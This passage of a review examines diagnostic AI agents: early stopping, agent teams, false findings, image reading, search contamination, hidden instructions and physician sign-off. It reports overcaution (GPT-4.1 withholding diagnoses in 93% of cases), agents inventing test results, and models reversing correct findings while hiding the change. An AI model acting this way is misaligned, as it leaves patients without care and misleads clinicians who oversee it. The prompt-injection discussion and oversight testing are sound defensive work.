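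*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* gives some idea of what an agent loses by stopping early. It presented 104 complex cases in three steps. Claude 3 Opus diagnosed 42% correctly after the history and physical examination, and 55% once it also had basic blood tests and imaging. The model received those results without having to request them, but an agent that stopped after the interview and ordered no tests would not have had them.

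Models also answer when they shouldn't in tasks that involve no test ordering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions, and five models still picked one of the wrong answers 55 to 81% of the time. The exam format may account for some of this, since it invites a choice. But on 861 open-ended health questions, the models still answered inappropriately 30% of the time on average, when they should have asked for more details, declined or referred the person to someone else. Safety instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A diagnostic agent is in much the same position as a model answering those exam questions if its last tool call accepts only the name of a disease, as MIRA's does.

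### A run that circles without progress

Some agents keep ordering tests without making progress. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies failures of AI agents in general, distinguishes repeating the same steps from failing to stop when the task is done. In a diagnostic work-up, the first looks like a string of identical or nearly identical orders, and the second like further tests after the diagnosis is clear.

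Nearly a third of the tool calls made by the smallest model that Schwethelm and colleagues tested were excessive requests, including repeats. Agents can also make extra web searches. One version of OpenManus searched the web 2,049 times across 204 cases, about four times as often as a version that was given less encouragement to use tools, but it correctly diagnosed only eight more of the 214 patients.

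More turns help an agent up to a point. In AgentClinic, GPT-4 was right in 25% of cases with a limit of 10 turns, 52% with 20 and 43% with 30. With 10, it often ran out of turns before naming any disease. With 30, it may have had more trouble using the longer conversation.

The set-up can also cause a run to end without a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave no answer in 93% of AgentClinic's NEJM cases when it received the images at the start, and they attribute its poor results to the model's internal safety restrictions. Bedi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 different instructions and tools, and it diagnosed 74% of the abdominal cases correctly. The patients were different too, but this result shows that the model can finish a work-up. It is therefore worth reading a few trajectories before concluding from a score near zero that a model lacks medical knowledge.

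### How errors pass from one agent to another

Developers sometimes divide a work-up among several agents. Bedi and colleagues built teams of three, in which the first agent gathered findings, the second labelled the laboratory values and the third named the disease. Their "Best of Breed" team combined the models that had scored highest on each task individually. It was right in 67.7% of the 1,190 test cases, while the most accurate team was right in 77.4%, a result the researchers call the Optimization Paradox.

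The two figures come from different teams, so they don't show one system getting worse after an upgrade:

| | Best of Breed | Most accurate team |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers findings | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Labels laboratory values | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Names the disease | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| Average number of tests | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Share of recommended types of test ordered | 46% | 71% |
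| Stopped gathering too early | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Third agent tried to order tests | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| Third agent invented results | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |

The errors began with the first agent, GPT-4o, which often stopped before it had the essential findings, especially the scans of patients with pancreatitis. The case then went to Gemini, which had to name a disease but was not allowed to order tests and had no way to send the case back. Lacking those findings, Gemini tried to order tests anyway in 165 cases and made up test results just as often.

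The top team got 174 cases right that Best of Breed got wrong. In these cases, Best of Breed invented results in 81 and gathered too little information in 63. Judging by the overall scores, Best of Breed solved about 58 cases that the top team missed.

The team chose GPT-4o to gather findings because of a flawed measure:

score = share of recommended types of test ordered / average number of tests

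On the final test cases, GPT-4o scored 0.46 / 3.6, or 0.13, in the Best of Breed team, and Gemini scored 0.71 / 6.5, or 0.11, in the top team. GPT-4o scored higher because it ordered so few tests, even though it left out more than half of the recommended ones. The researchers had set a minimum of 50% of the recommended tests to prevent this. GPT-4o met it when working alone on the development cases but fell below it in the team. Across all 34 systems, the score was almost unrelated to accuracy.

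Teams of three different models had lower accuracy. Bedi and colleagues suspect that models from different companies communicate badly with one another, but a better explanation seems to be that too little information was passed to an agent inclined to fill the gaps. Four of these six teams used GPT-4o to gather findings, and no team that did so exceeded 72%, whichever other models it used. Replacing only GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Best of Breed team raised accuracy from 67.7% to 73.2%. Replacing only the third agent, Gemini, with Llama 3.3 raised it to 71.9%.

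A team could avoid much of this if the diagnosing agent could send a case back and request a particular test. Developers would still have to test the whole team together, because GPT-4o gathered less information in the team than on its own.

### What a reviewer can see

Some of these errors stand out in a trajectory, while others leave nothing to find:

| Error | What the record contains | How to find it |
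|---|---|---|
| Malformed order | An error message | A program can count them |
| Repeated order | Two similar calls | A program finds exact repeats; different names for one test need judgment |
| Invented result | A value that no tool returned | A program can compare the report with the results |
| Misread result | A thought that contradicts an observation | Someone has to compare the two |
| Hypothesis kept too long | Rising confidence after contrary findings | Someone has to judge what each finding means |
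| Skipped examination | No call of that type | A checklist for the patient's complaint |
| Test or question never considered | Nothing | Someone has to think of it independently |

Well-written reasoning makes the last of these harder to notice. Braitsch and colleagues scored 1,008 pieces of written reasoning from OncoRounds on a scale designed for doctors. They found that 91% reached the threshold for high quality, and they identified a specific error in only 9%. Yet fewer than half of the models' diagnoses were fully correct in the first round, and fewer still in the last. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, so the written reasoning is some evidence of accuracy. But an agent can reason very well from the findings it has without ever mentioning the one it needed.

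If an agent diagnoses the breathless woman with asthma, a reviewer would be safer reading her complaint before the agent's explanation, which will probably sound convincing. From the complaint alone, the reviewer can list the dangerous conditions that could cause it and the findings that would rule each one out, then search the record for those findings. A clot in the lungs would be near the top of the list, and the reviewer would quickly see that nobody had asked about her legs.

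## How far can the agent trust its imaging, literature searches, records and patients?

Suppose a doctor examined the breathless woman's legs last year, at a visit about a rash, and typed "calves normal". The record system has copied those words into today's note. If an agent reads the note and lowers the probability of a clot, it has reasoned correctly from a false observation, so a reviewer who compares its thoughts with its observations will find no mistake.

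In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much false observations reduce an agent's accuracy. At each step, their agent, Decision2Care, assigns a probability to every option on a fixed list rather than writing free text. It correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions from the Boston records. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal findings, accuracy fell to 22.2%.

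The agent's confidence gave some protection against false results. Normally it was confident enough to keep about half of the cases instead of passing them to a doctor, but with the false results it kept only 4.2%. Low confidence is appropriate here, because a false normal result leaves the symptoms unexplained. A result that supports the wrong disease is more dangerous. In one run, the agent made four wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Each time, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. Without that report, it got three of the four right. The reports weren't necessarily wrong. One described bleeding after a gallbladder operation, while the hospital had recorded the inflamed gallbladder that led to the operation.

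### Reading the report or reading the scan

When MIRA or Decision2Care orders a scan, it receives a radiologist's written report. Most test systems work this way, so their scores are little evidence of how well agents read images themselves. Removing the CT reports lowered Decision2Care's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points among the 303 patients who had one, while removing the routine blood tests, the examination or the vital signs changed it by at most 1.3 points.

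*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten leading models on hospital patients in South Africa. By accident, some radiology reports reached the models as images too blurred to read. Most models then scored lower, even though they still had the scans. They evidently couldn't get everything in the report from the scan, although the blurred text may also have led some of them to invent findings.

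*ModaLens* (2026) separated the two sources deliberately. It put one yes-or-no question to a medical image model about each of 3,199 cases:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question, report and image | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| Question and report | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Question only | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Question and image | 77.3% | 47.9% |

The correct answer was "yes" in 84.6% of cases, so a model could reach that accuracy by always answering "yes". Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on the "yes" cases and the accuracy on the "no" cases. With the image alone, the model's balanced accuracy was no better than chance. A developer who saw only the 93.1% could easily have concluded that the model was good at reading images.

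### Agents that do read images

Other models read images better, but according to the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), the evidence comes mainly from chest X-rays, questions about single images and report writing, which are all much smaller tasks than a whole work-up.

One way to improve image reading is to let the agent consult several specialised programs. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mind the Tool Failures* with six programs that detect diseases on chest X-rays. The table gives average accuracy over six collections of images.

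| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the image directly | 54.6% |
| Best single specialised program | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the image directly | 75.0% |
| Majority vote of the six programs | 77.6% |
| Hulu-Med, a medical model, reading the image directly | 78.9% |
| Agent trained to weigh the programs' answers | 82.2% |

The programs failed on different images, so combining them helped. But a simple vote among six programs can tie, and counting ties as "disease present" instead of "disease absent" lowered the vote's accuracy from 77.6% to 70.9%.

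Gan and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning. If *p* is the probability it gives to the disease, and *y* is 1 when the disease is present and 0 when it is absent, the main part of the reward is

1 − (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>

The agent earns another 0.1 for overruling a wrong majority and loses 0.1 for overruling a correct one, so it learns when to distrust a consensus. Three programs brought most of the benefit, and using six added little more.

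Accuracy flatters all these readers, because many of the findings are absent from most images. The F1 score gives no credit for correctly reporting that nothing is there:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

where precision is the share of reported findings that are real. The trained agent's average F1 was 57.8%, the highest in the comparison but much less impressive than its accuracy.

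*RadAgents* (2025) describes another chest X-ray agent, which answered 73.6% of questions correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o. The agent retrieves images to compare with the patient's, and without that step it scored 66.9%.

CT is harder because a single scan contains many slices. In Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues' *RadAgent* (2026), an older image model drafts a report on a chest CT, and the agent uses ten tools to check the draft against a list of nine areas. Average F1 over 18 conditions rose by 5.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 35%. That works out to a rise from about 16% to 22%, so the finished reports still missed or invented many findings.

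Even a model that reads images well can miss a second finding. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases with imaging and concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. On the breathless woman's scan, a model that did this might report a patch of pneumonia and miss the clot beside it. One of the researchers works for a company in the field. They also chose cases with features known to mislead models, so their result is a reason to check for this error but doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary patients.

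The agent also has to pass each tool's output correctly to the next one. *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for this, with simulated image tools that never failed. In a later revision, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 69% of the tasks at the easiest level and 33% at the hardest. It often planned a sensible sequence of tools and then gave one of them the wrong input, a problem that better image readers alone wouldn't fix.

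### How an error passes down the chain

Return to the 1,000 women of whom 200 have a clot. Suppose a program reads their CT scans with a sensitivity of 90%. It flags 180 of the clots and misses 20. If the agent drops the diagnosis after every negative reading, it will miss at least those 20 women, or 10% of the clots, however well it reasons. If it also mishandles 5% of the clots that the program did flag, it will find only 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. In general, when no later step can recover what an earlier one missed,

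overall sensitivity = *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × … × *s<sub>n</sub>*

where each *s* is the share of the remaining cases that a step passes on correctly.

Errors build up most in long chains of steps. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a Mayo Clinic design with nine agents for injured patients that cover every step from choosing the scan to alerting the doctor. It was a proof of concept that nobody had tested prospectively. If nine steps in a row each handled 98% of cases correctly and none caught an earlier mistake, only 83% of cases would get through without an error.

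The agent in the example should treat a negative reading as evidence with a known error rate. If the program's specificity is 95%, it correctly clears 760 of the 800 women without a clot. Of the 780 women with a negative reading, 20 have a clot, so the probability of a clot after a negative reading is 2.6%. If the pre-test probability had been 50%, the same reading would have left it at 9.5%. An agent can do this calculation only if it knows the program's sensitivity and specificity, so the program should return both with each result.

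Agents don't reliably weigh readings this way. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 radiology images, then gave them a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from an image tool, but in 10 of 13 when a sentence attributed it to a radiologist. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers almost every time with either source (15 and 16 of 18 cases), even though it had been the most accurate of the four before seeing the false findings.

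The radiologist's supposed opinion arrived as ordinary text and the tool's finding as structured data, so the format may have mattered as much as the source. Opus 5's resistance to the tool is only partly reassuring, because it gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that it was mostly ignoring the tool.

The models' explanations hid the change. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal dome shape. After the false claim, it reported that the dome was gone, as if it had seen this on the image. A doctor who read only the second explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the model had reversed its finding.

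Checking with tools can help an agent resist a suggestion. Roschewitz and colleagues added a false hint to the requests for 1,000 CT reports, such as a remark that the scan seemed to show hardened arteries. RadAgent, which uses tools to check a draft report, kept 83.7% of the findings it had originally got right, compared with 58.9% for the model that wrote the drafts. When a hint did change the answer, RadAgent acknowledged the influence in its report or working notes 37% of the time, while the drafting model never did.

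### What a literature search adds

A literature search can turn up a rare disease that an agent overlooked or a guideline newer than its training data. MIRA can't search the literature. Ferber and colleagues suggest that a search tool like the one in the latest version of AMIE might close some of the remaining gaps in MIRA's treatment decisions.

It is less clear how much searching improves diagnosis. In AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues found that some models used retrieved information much better than others, though all the models they tested are now old. The version of OpenManus described earlier, which searched far more, diagnosed only slightly more patients correctly. Its instructions also differed, so the searches may not explain even that small gain. A fair test would run one agent on the same cases with and without search, and count both the diagnoses that searching corrected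 and those it made wrong.

A search can easily reinforce the agent's current guess. If the agent suspects asthma and searches for "asthma attack after a flight", it will find articles about asthma and air travel. These may not mention clots, and the agent may take them as support for asthma. It would do better to search for the findings ("sudden breathlessness after a long flight"), or to search separately for each disease on its list and look for evidence against it.

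Search results can also be poor evidence. A study of outpatients may give a specificity for the D-dimer test that is far too high for inpatients, who often have other illnesses that raise D-dimer. Copies of a retracted paper may stay online without the retraction notice. The agent may also cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it, or cite a paper that doesn't exist. Software can check whether a paper exists and whether the journal has retracted it. But somebody has to read the relevant passage to check that it supports the claim, so the agent should quote it.

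### When a search finds the test case

Many benchmarks use published cases, so an agent that enters a patient's unusual findings into a search engine may find the original article and its diagnosis. Its score then measures how well it searches rather than how well it chooses tests.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that general research agents can retrieve the exact test question and its answer, including questions from PubMedQA, a test built from medical research abstracts. A specialised search engine doesn't prevent this if its library includes the material used to build the test. The study used a language model to inspect the retrieved pages and separate leaked answers from legitimate background knowledge. A diagnostic agent could legitimately use a report on another patient with the same rare disease, but not the report on the patient it is being tested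 on.

The simplest way to stop an agent from finding a test case's answer online is to ban searching, as Microsoft's 2025 study did for both agents and doctors. Another option is to use cases that aren't on the open web. MIMIC-IV requires registration, and Sharma and colleagues published only four of their 32 cases.

To test searching itself, researchers can block the article each case came from and every page published after it. Some copies of the cases will probably still get through, for example in a news story or a lecture handout, so researchers should keep the full search log, check it for each case, and report accuracy with and without the cases that seem to have leaked.

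### Records that repeat a mistake

Copying makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose the breathless woman has a 10% chance of asthma, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a note of "history of asthma" triples the odds, raising the probability to 25%. If five doctors had each reached that conclusion independently, the odds would rise by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, and the probability to 96%. If four of them copied the first, the probability should stay at 25%. An agent that reads all five notes can't tell these cases apart unless the record system shows where each statement came from.

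Old results cause a related problem. A clear chest X-ray from before the flight can't show what has happened since, and last year's creatinine may not show whether contrast dye is safe today. The agent needs the date of every value and has to consider whether the result could have changed. MIRA's evaluation largely avoids this problem because its tools return only the earliest available value of each test, to show the patient as they were on arrival.

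Medication lists are often unreliable. Ferber and colleagues cite a study in which 53.6% of patients admitted to hospital had at least one unintended discrepancy in their medicines. Compiling the best possible list took a median of 24 minutes, which emergency doctors rarely have. MIRA recorded 95.2% of the medicines on the reference lists by questioning simulated patients, but those patients had been given the lists, whereas a real patient might remember only "a small white pill for my heart".

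Some of the reference lists lacked a dose or a frequency, and MIRA filled in a plausible one. That could save a pharmacist time if the entry were marked as a guess. Without that mark, the next doctor or agent would read the guess as something the patient had said.

### Patients and hostile instructions

An agent's accuracy depends heavily on the history the patient gives. When Bao and colleagues withheld the history from Decision2Care, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%. A patient who forgets to mention a flight or mistakes a swollen calf for a strained muscle could therefore seriously mislead the agent without meaning to.

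Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA with six kinds of altered patient, using 80 cases for each. They changed the patient's sex, made the patient very anxious, had the patient insist on being healthy or on having cancer, or had the patient speak only German or only French. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 percentage points. It fell most when they changed the patient's sex (95% interval 2.5 to 17.5 points), but that fall was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for making six comparisons.

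They conclude that MIRA's performance was stable. That seems too strong, because 80 cases are too few to rule out an important effect. A real 10-point fall in accuracy would mean one more wrong diagnosis for every ten patients, so the change of sex should be tested on more cases. Schmidgall and colleagues did find large falls in accuracy when they gave simulated doctors biases. They also found that an agent's score depended on which model played the patient, so a result with one simulated patient may not hold with another.

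Someone could also try to manipulate the agent by hiding an instruction in a message, a web page or an uploaded letter. Ferber and colleagues tested hostile instructions only on the simulated patient, which never revealed the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the benchmark is hard to cheat, but it doesn't show whether MIRA would follow a hostile instruction.

### Limiting the damage

The best protection against a false observation is a second test that fails for different reasons. The probability that two tests both miss a disease is

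P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

Suppose a second program, also with 90% sensitivity, reads the scans of the 200 women with clots. If its errors are independent of the first program's, the two together miss only 2 women, but if it misses the same women as the first, they still miss 20. The second reading also increases false alarms among the 800 women without clots, from 40 to 78 if the programs' errors are independent and each has 95% specificity.

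A second opinion on the same image is often less independent than it looks. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) studied a skin-lesion agent in which an image tool and a language model each judged whether a lesion was cancer. When the researchers tampered with the images, the two were often wrong on the same image. Because there were only two possible answers, they agreed whenever both were wrong, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The comparison missed between 43% and 71% of the cases in which at least one of the two was wrong. For the breathless woman, an ultrasound of her legs would be a better check than a second program reading the same CT, because a blurred or mislabelled scan would mislead both programs.

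Recording the source of every finding makes errors easier to trace. The entry should include who or what produced the finding, when, and whether someone copied it from an earlier note. If a radiologist later corrects a report, the program can then find every decision that relied on it. Bao and colleagues' method of removing one result and repeating the diagnosis could also help before treatment starts. If the diagnosis changes when a single report is removed, a doctor should recheck that report. These repeats can be quick and cheap, since Decision2Care completes a whole work-up in about two seconds for less than a cent.

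The agent should treat everything it retrieves as data, not as instructions, including patients' messages and text inside images. If a web page contains the sentence "do not order a CT for this patient", the agent may report the sentence but should not cancel the scan because of it. Labelling outside text as untrusted helps, but the model still reads it alongside its real instructions and could confuse the two. The surrounding program should therefore also block any order change based only on retrieved text until a doctor approves it.

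## What is known from real patients, and who checks the agent's orders?

Requiring a doctor to approve the agent's orders protects patients only if the doctor notices the wrong ones. Simulations can't show whether doctors will, and there is still little evidence from real patients. Researchers have compared a language model with doctors on past emergency records and let a chatbot interview clinic patients while a physician watched. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which a diagnostic agent ordered tests for real patients. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, reviewed the field in November and found mostly technical tests and proofs of concept, with little prospective evaluation in routine care.

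### Second opinions on past emergencies

The best-known comparison, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), used the records of 79 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-IV. For three points in each visit, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis from what the record contained by then. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and usually couldn't tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

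| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Science* published the study in April 2026, with 76 patients and similar figures at triage of about 67% for o1 and 50 to 55% for the physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working, but the model flagged a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that as the cause.

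In the preprint, o1 led the better of two physicians by nine patients at triage and three at admission. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) presents this as a win over emergency doctors, but two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and they read records without seeing the patients.

The model ordered no tests itself. The hospital's doctors had chosen them all, and a nurse had already asked the triage questions. By the time of admission, the record may also reflect what those doctors suspected. Brodeur and colleagues call the task a proof of concept and point out that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

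### A chatbot that interviewed clinic patients

Some of the same Boston physicians worked with Google to study its medical chatbot, AMIE. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) invited patients with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic to chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the complaint, suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and wrote a summary for the clinician. It chose its own questions, as a diagnostic agent does, but it couldn't order tests, examine patients or read their records.

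A supervising physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to step in if the patient asked to stop, or if the physician saw serious distress caused by the chat, a risk of someone being hurt, or potential for clinical harm. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them went on to their appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation.

Supervisors sometimes added to what AMIE said or corrected it. Brodeur and colleagues describe three cases. One supervisor asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports corrections or additions in as many as six chats.

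Zero stops doesn't mean zero risk. If the true rate of stops is *r*, the probability of seeing none in *n* chats is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

For 98 patients, the limit is about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study period, so a 3% rate would mean about 44 stopped chats if every patient had used AMIE. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

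Even that would apply only to similar patients. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer and English listed as their main language. The breathless woman would probably have gone straight to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognised how urgent her case was. A supervisor can also fail to notice that AMIE hasn't asked a question it should have.

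Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's record. AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and in the top seven in 90%. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the diagnoses used to score AMIE rested partly on the physicians' judgment.

AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up that neither patients nor clinicians saw. Reviewers who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between its plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' as more practical and more cost-effective. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how AMIE would order tests, and the result isn't encouraging. The clinicians had an advantage, though, because they could examine the patient, read the record and usually read AMIE's chat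 too.

AMIE grew more confident as each conversation went on, but its confidence was not associated with accuracy. A rule that ended the interview at a set confidence level would therefore have been unreliable with these patients.

Clinicians who had read the summary found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether AMIE led to fewer missed diagnoses, fewer tests or shorter visits. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that the design doesn't support claims about how effective AMIE is compared with usual care. They work at Google, whose parent company funded the study.

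### Trials that are running or planned

Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a trial with Included Health, an American provider of online care. The trial will randomly assign consenting patients nationwide to compare AI-supported care with standard practice. Google reported in June 2026 that the study had launched. Clinicians can't physically examine patients during online visits, so the results may not apply well to hospitals.

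Google Research's larger study, *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five ways for an AI agent to interview them about their symptoms. This can show which interview works best, but not whether people do better with an agent than without one, because an agent interviewed everyone.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO, its panel of simulated doctors, at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Microsoft has given no start date.

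The announced design doesn't include carrying out the agent's orders. Unless the hospital does so, MAI-DxO will get no result for any test that the physicians didn't order. The researchers could pay for some harmless extra tests, such as more measurements on blood already in the laboratory, but they couldn't ethically do a biopsy just to give the agent a result.

All of this hospital evidence, including MIMIC-IV and the planned Microsoft study, comes from one academic medical centre in Boston. An agent that does well there might do worse in a rural hospital with different patients, equipment and record-keeping.

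### From a suggestion to an order

A hospital that wants to let an agent order tests can put several safeguards between the agent and the patient. The table lists them in the order the hospital would probably introduce them.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to records | Orders and changes the agent makes by itself | Bad advice that a doctor follows |
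| A limited set of tools | Actions outside its job, such as discharging a patient | A permitted test ordered for a bad reason |
| Drafts held as pending orders | Orders that someone cancels in time | Everything, if nobody looks at the queue |
| Fixed checks by ordinary software | Duplicates, recorded allergies, known dangerous combinations | A sensible-looking order for the wrong disease |
| A physician's signature | Orders that don't suit this patient | Tests the agent never proposed |
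| A log and a way to stop the agent | Faults that recur across patients | Harm to the first patients affected |

Suppose the agent drafts an order for a CT scan with contrast dye for the breathless woman. The order waits in the record system, marked as coming from the agent, and the scanner's staff can't see it yet. A program checks whether she has already had the same scan today, whether she has reacted to contrast dye before, and whether a recent creatinine result shows that her kidneys can handle the dye. If she has no recent result, the program requests the blood test first or flags the missing result to her doctor, who may decide that the scan can't wait.

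These checks are reliable because they are simple, but they work only if the record is right. If nobody has entered the patient's allergy, the order will pass. Doctors also learn to ignore warnings when they see too many. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Blocking a short list of clearly dangerous orders is safer than adding a warning to every order with a small risk.

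Requiring a signature could also harm the patient if it delays the CT order by an hour. Each pending order therefore needs a deadline, after which the system should contact a named doctor rather than approve the order automatically.

Safeguards that act on orders cannot catch a test the agent never ordered. A hospital could add a check when the agent tries to close a case. For sudden breathlessness, for example, the program could require the agent to explain why a clot is unlikely and list the findings that support this. The agent could still write something unconvincing, but a doctor would have a specific statement to challenge.

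The log should also identify the exact model. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become too slow. They expected minimal loss of quality. If errors appeared later, though, a hospital would want to know which model had assessed each patient. If the hospital stops an agent, a doctor should take over each unfinished case, because cancelling every pending order could cancel a scan that a patient urgently needs.

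Existing patient-facing services vary in how closely people supervise them. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, and report that a physician has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis and has them hand over to nurses. In an earlier simulated study, AMIE took the history but gave its diagnosis and plan only to a supervising physician, so the patient never saw unchecked advice.

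Another option is to have several specialists review the agent's work. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* describes three agents, built with Oxford University, that summarise cancer patients' records, work out how far the disease has spread and draft treatment plans. The drafts go to a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss each patient. A pilot was due to begin in early 2026. A group may be more likely to catch an error than one doctor, but emergency departments could not hold a meeting about every blood test.

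### Do doctors notice wrong advice?

Often they don't. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence automation bias, and several experiments have measured it in medicine.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points when a deliberately biased AI model gave them predictions. Showing them the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model hardly helped, even though the highlighted areas were sometimes irrelevant to the diagnosis.

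Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In another 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

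A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues comes closer to testing a diagnostic agent, because its advice came from a language model. All 44 physicians had training in using AI. Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those who saw advice without errors.

These experiments used written cases or stored images, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good agent would make. Doctors might do better with a real patient whose condition contradicts the advice, or they might do worse, because an error is harder to notice when the previous hundred orders were fine.

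Doctors can also ignore good advice. Brodeur and colleagues' paper, which includes the emergency study, compares its results with an earlier experiment on six difficult cases. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, while physicians using GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians with ordinary reference tools scored 74%. When a doctor checks an agent, the pair may therefore do worse than the better of the two would alone.

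### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of physician sign-off argue that it will stop working as soon as a ward gets busy. Suppose a doctor supervises an agent that drafts 12 orders for each of 20 patients in a shift. Spending 30 seconds checking each order against the record would take two hours. Spending five seconds on each would take 20 minutes, but five seconds is enough time to notice a scan of the wrong body part, not to consider whether the patient needs a scan.

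The AMIE study gives a small example of the problem. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the summary or transcript before the visit. This was partly because research staff had to email the files, but it happened even though the study was closely supervised and each clinician had few such patients.

Senior doctors already review trainees' decisions this way, and supervisors in the AMIE study compared AMIE to a resident, a doctor in specialist training. The comparison is limited because a resident sees the patient, can call for help when something feels wrong, and doesn't produce 240 orders in a shift.

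A better approach is to ask the doctor for fewer signatures but a closer check of the riskier decisions. The doctor could approve routine blood tests as a group but would have to open the record before approving a scan with radiation, an invasive test or a decision to close the case. For these, the doctor could also enter their own leading diagnosis before seeing the agent's, though this would take back some of the time the agent was meant to save.

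A hospital can also measure whether sign-off works. It could occasionally add a deliberately wrong order to the queue, count how many of these the doctors reject, and have software cancel each one before anyone acts on it. If the doctors approve 15 out of 20, they are catching only a quarter of such errors, and the hospital should reduce their workload or restrict what the agent may order. Airport security similarly tests luggage screeners by showing images of fake weapons on their screens.

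### What regulators require

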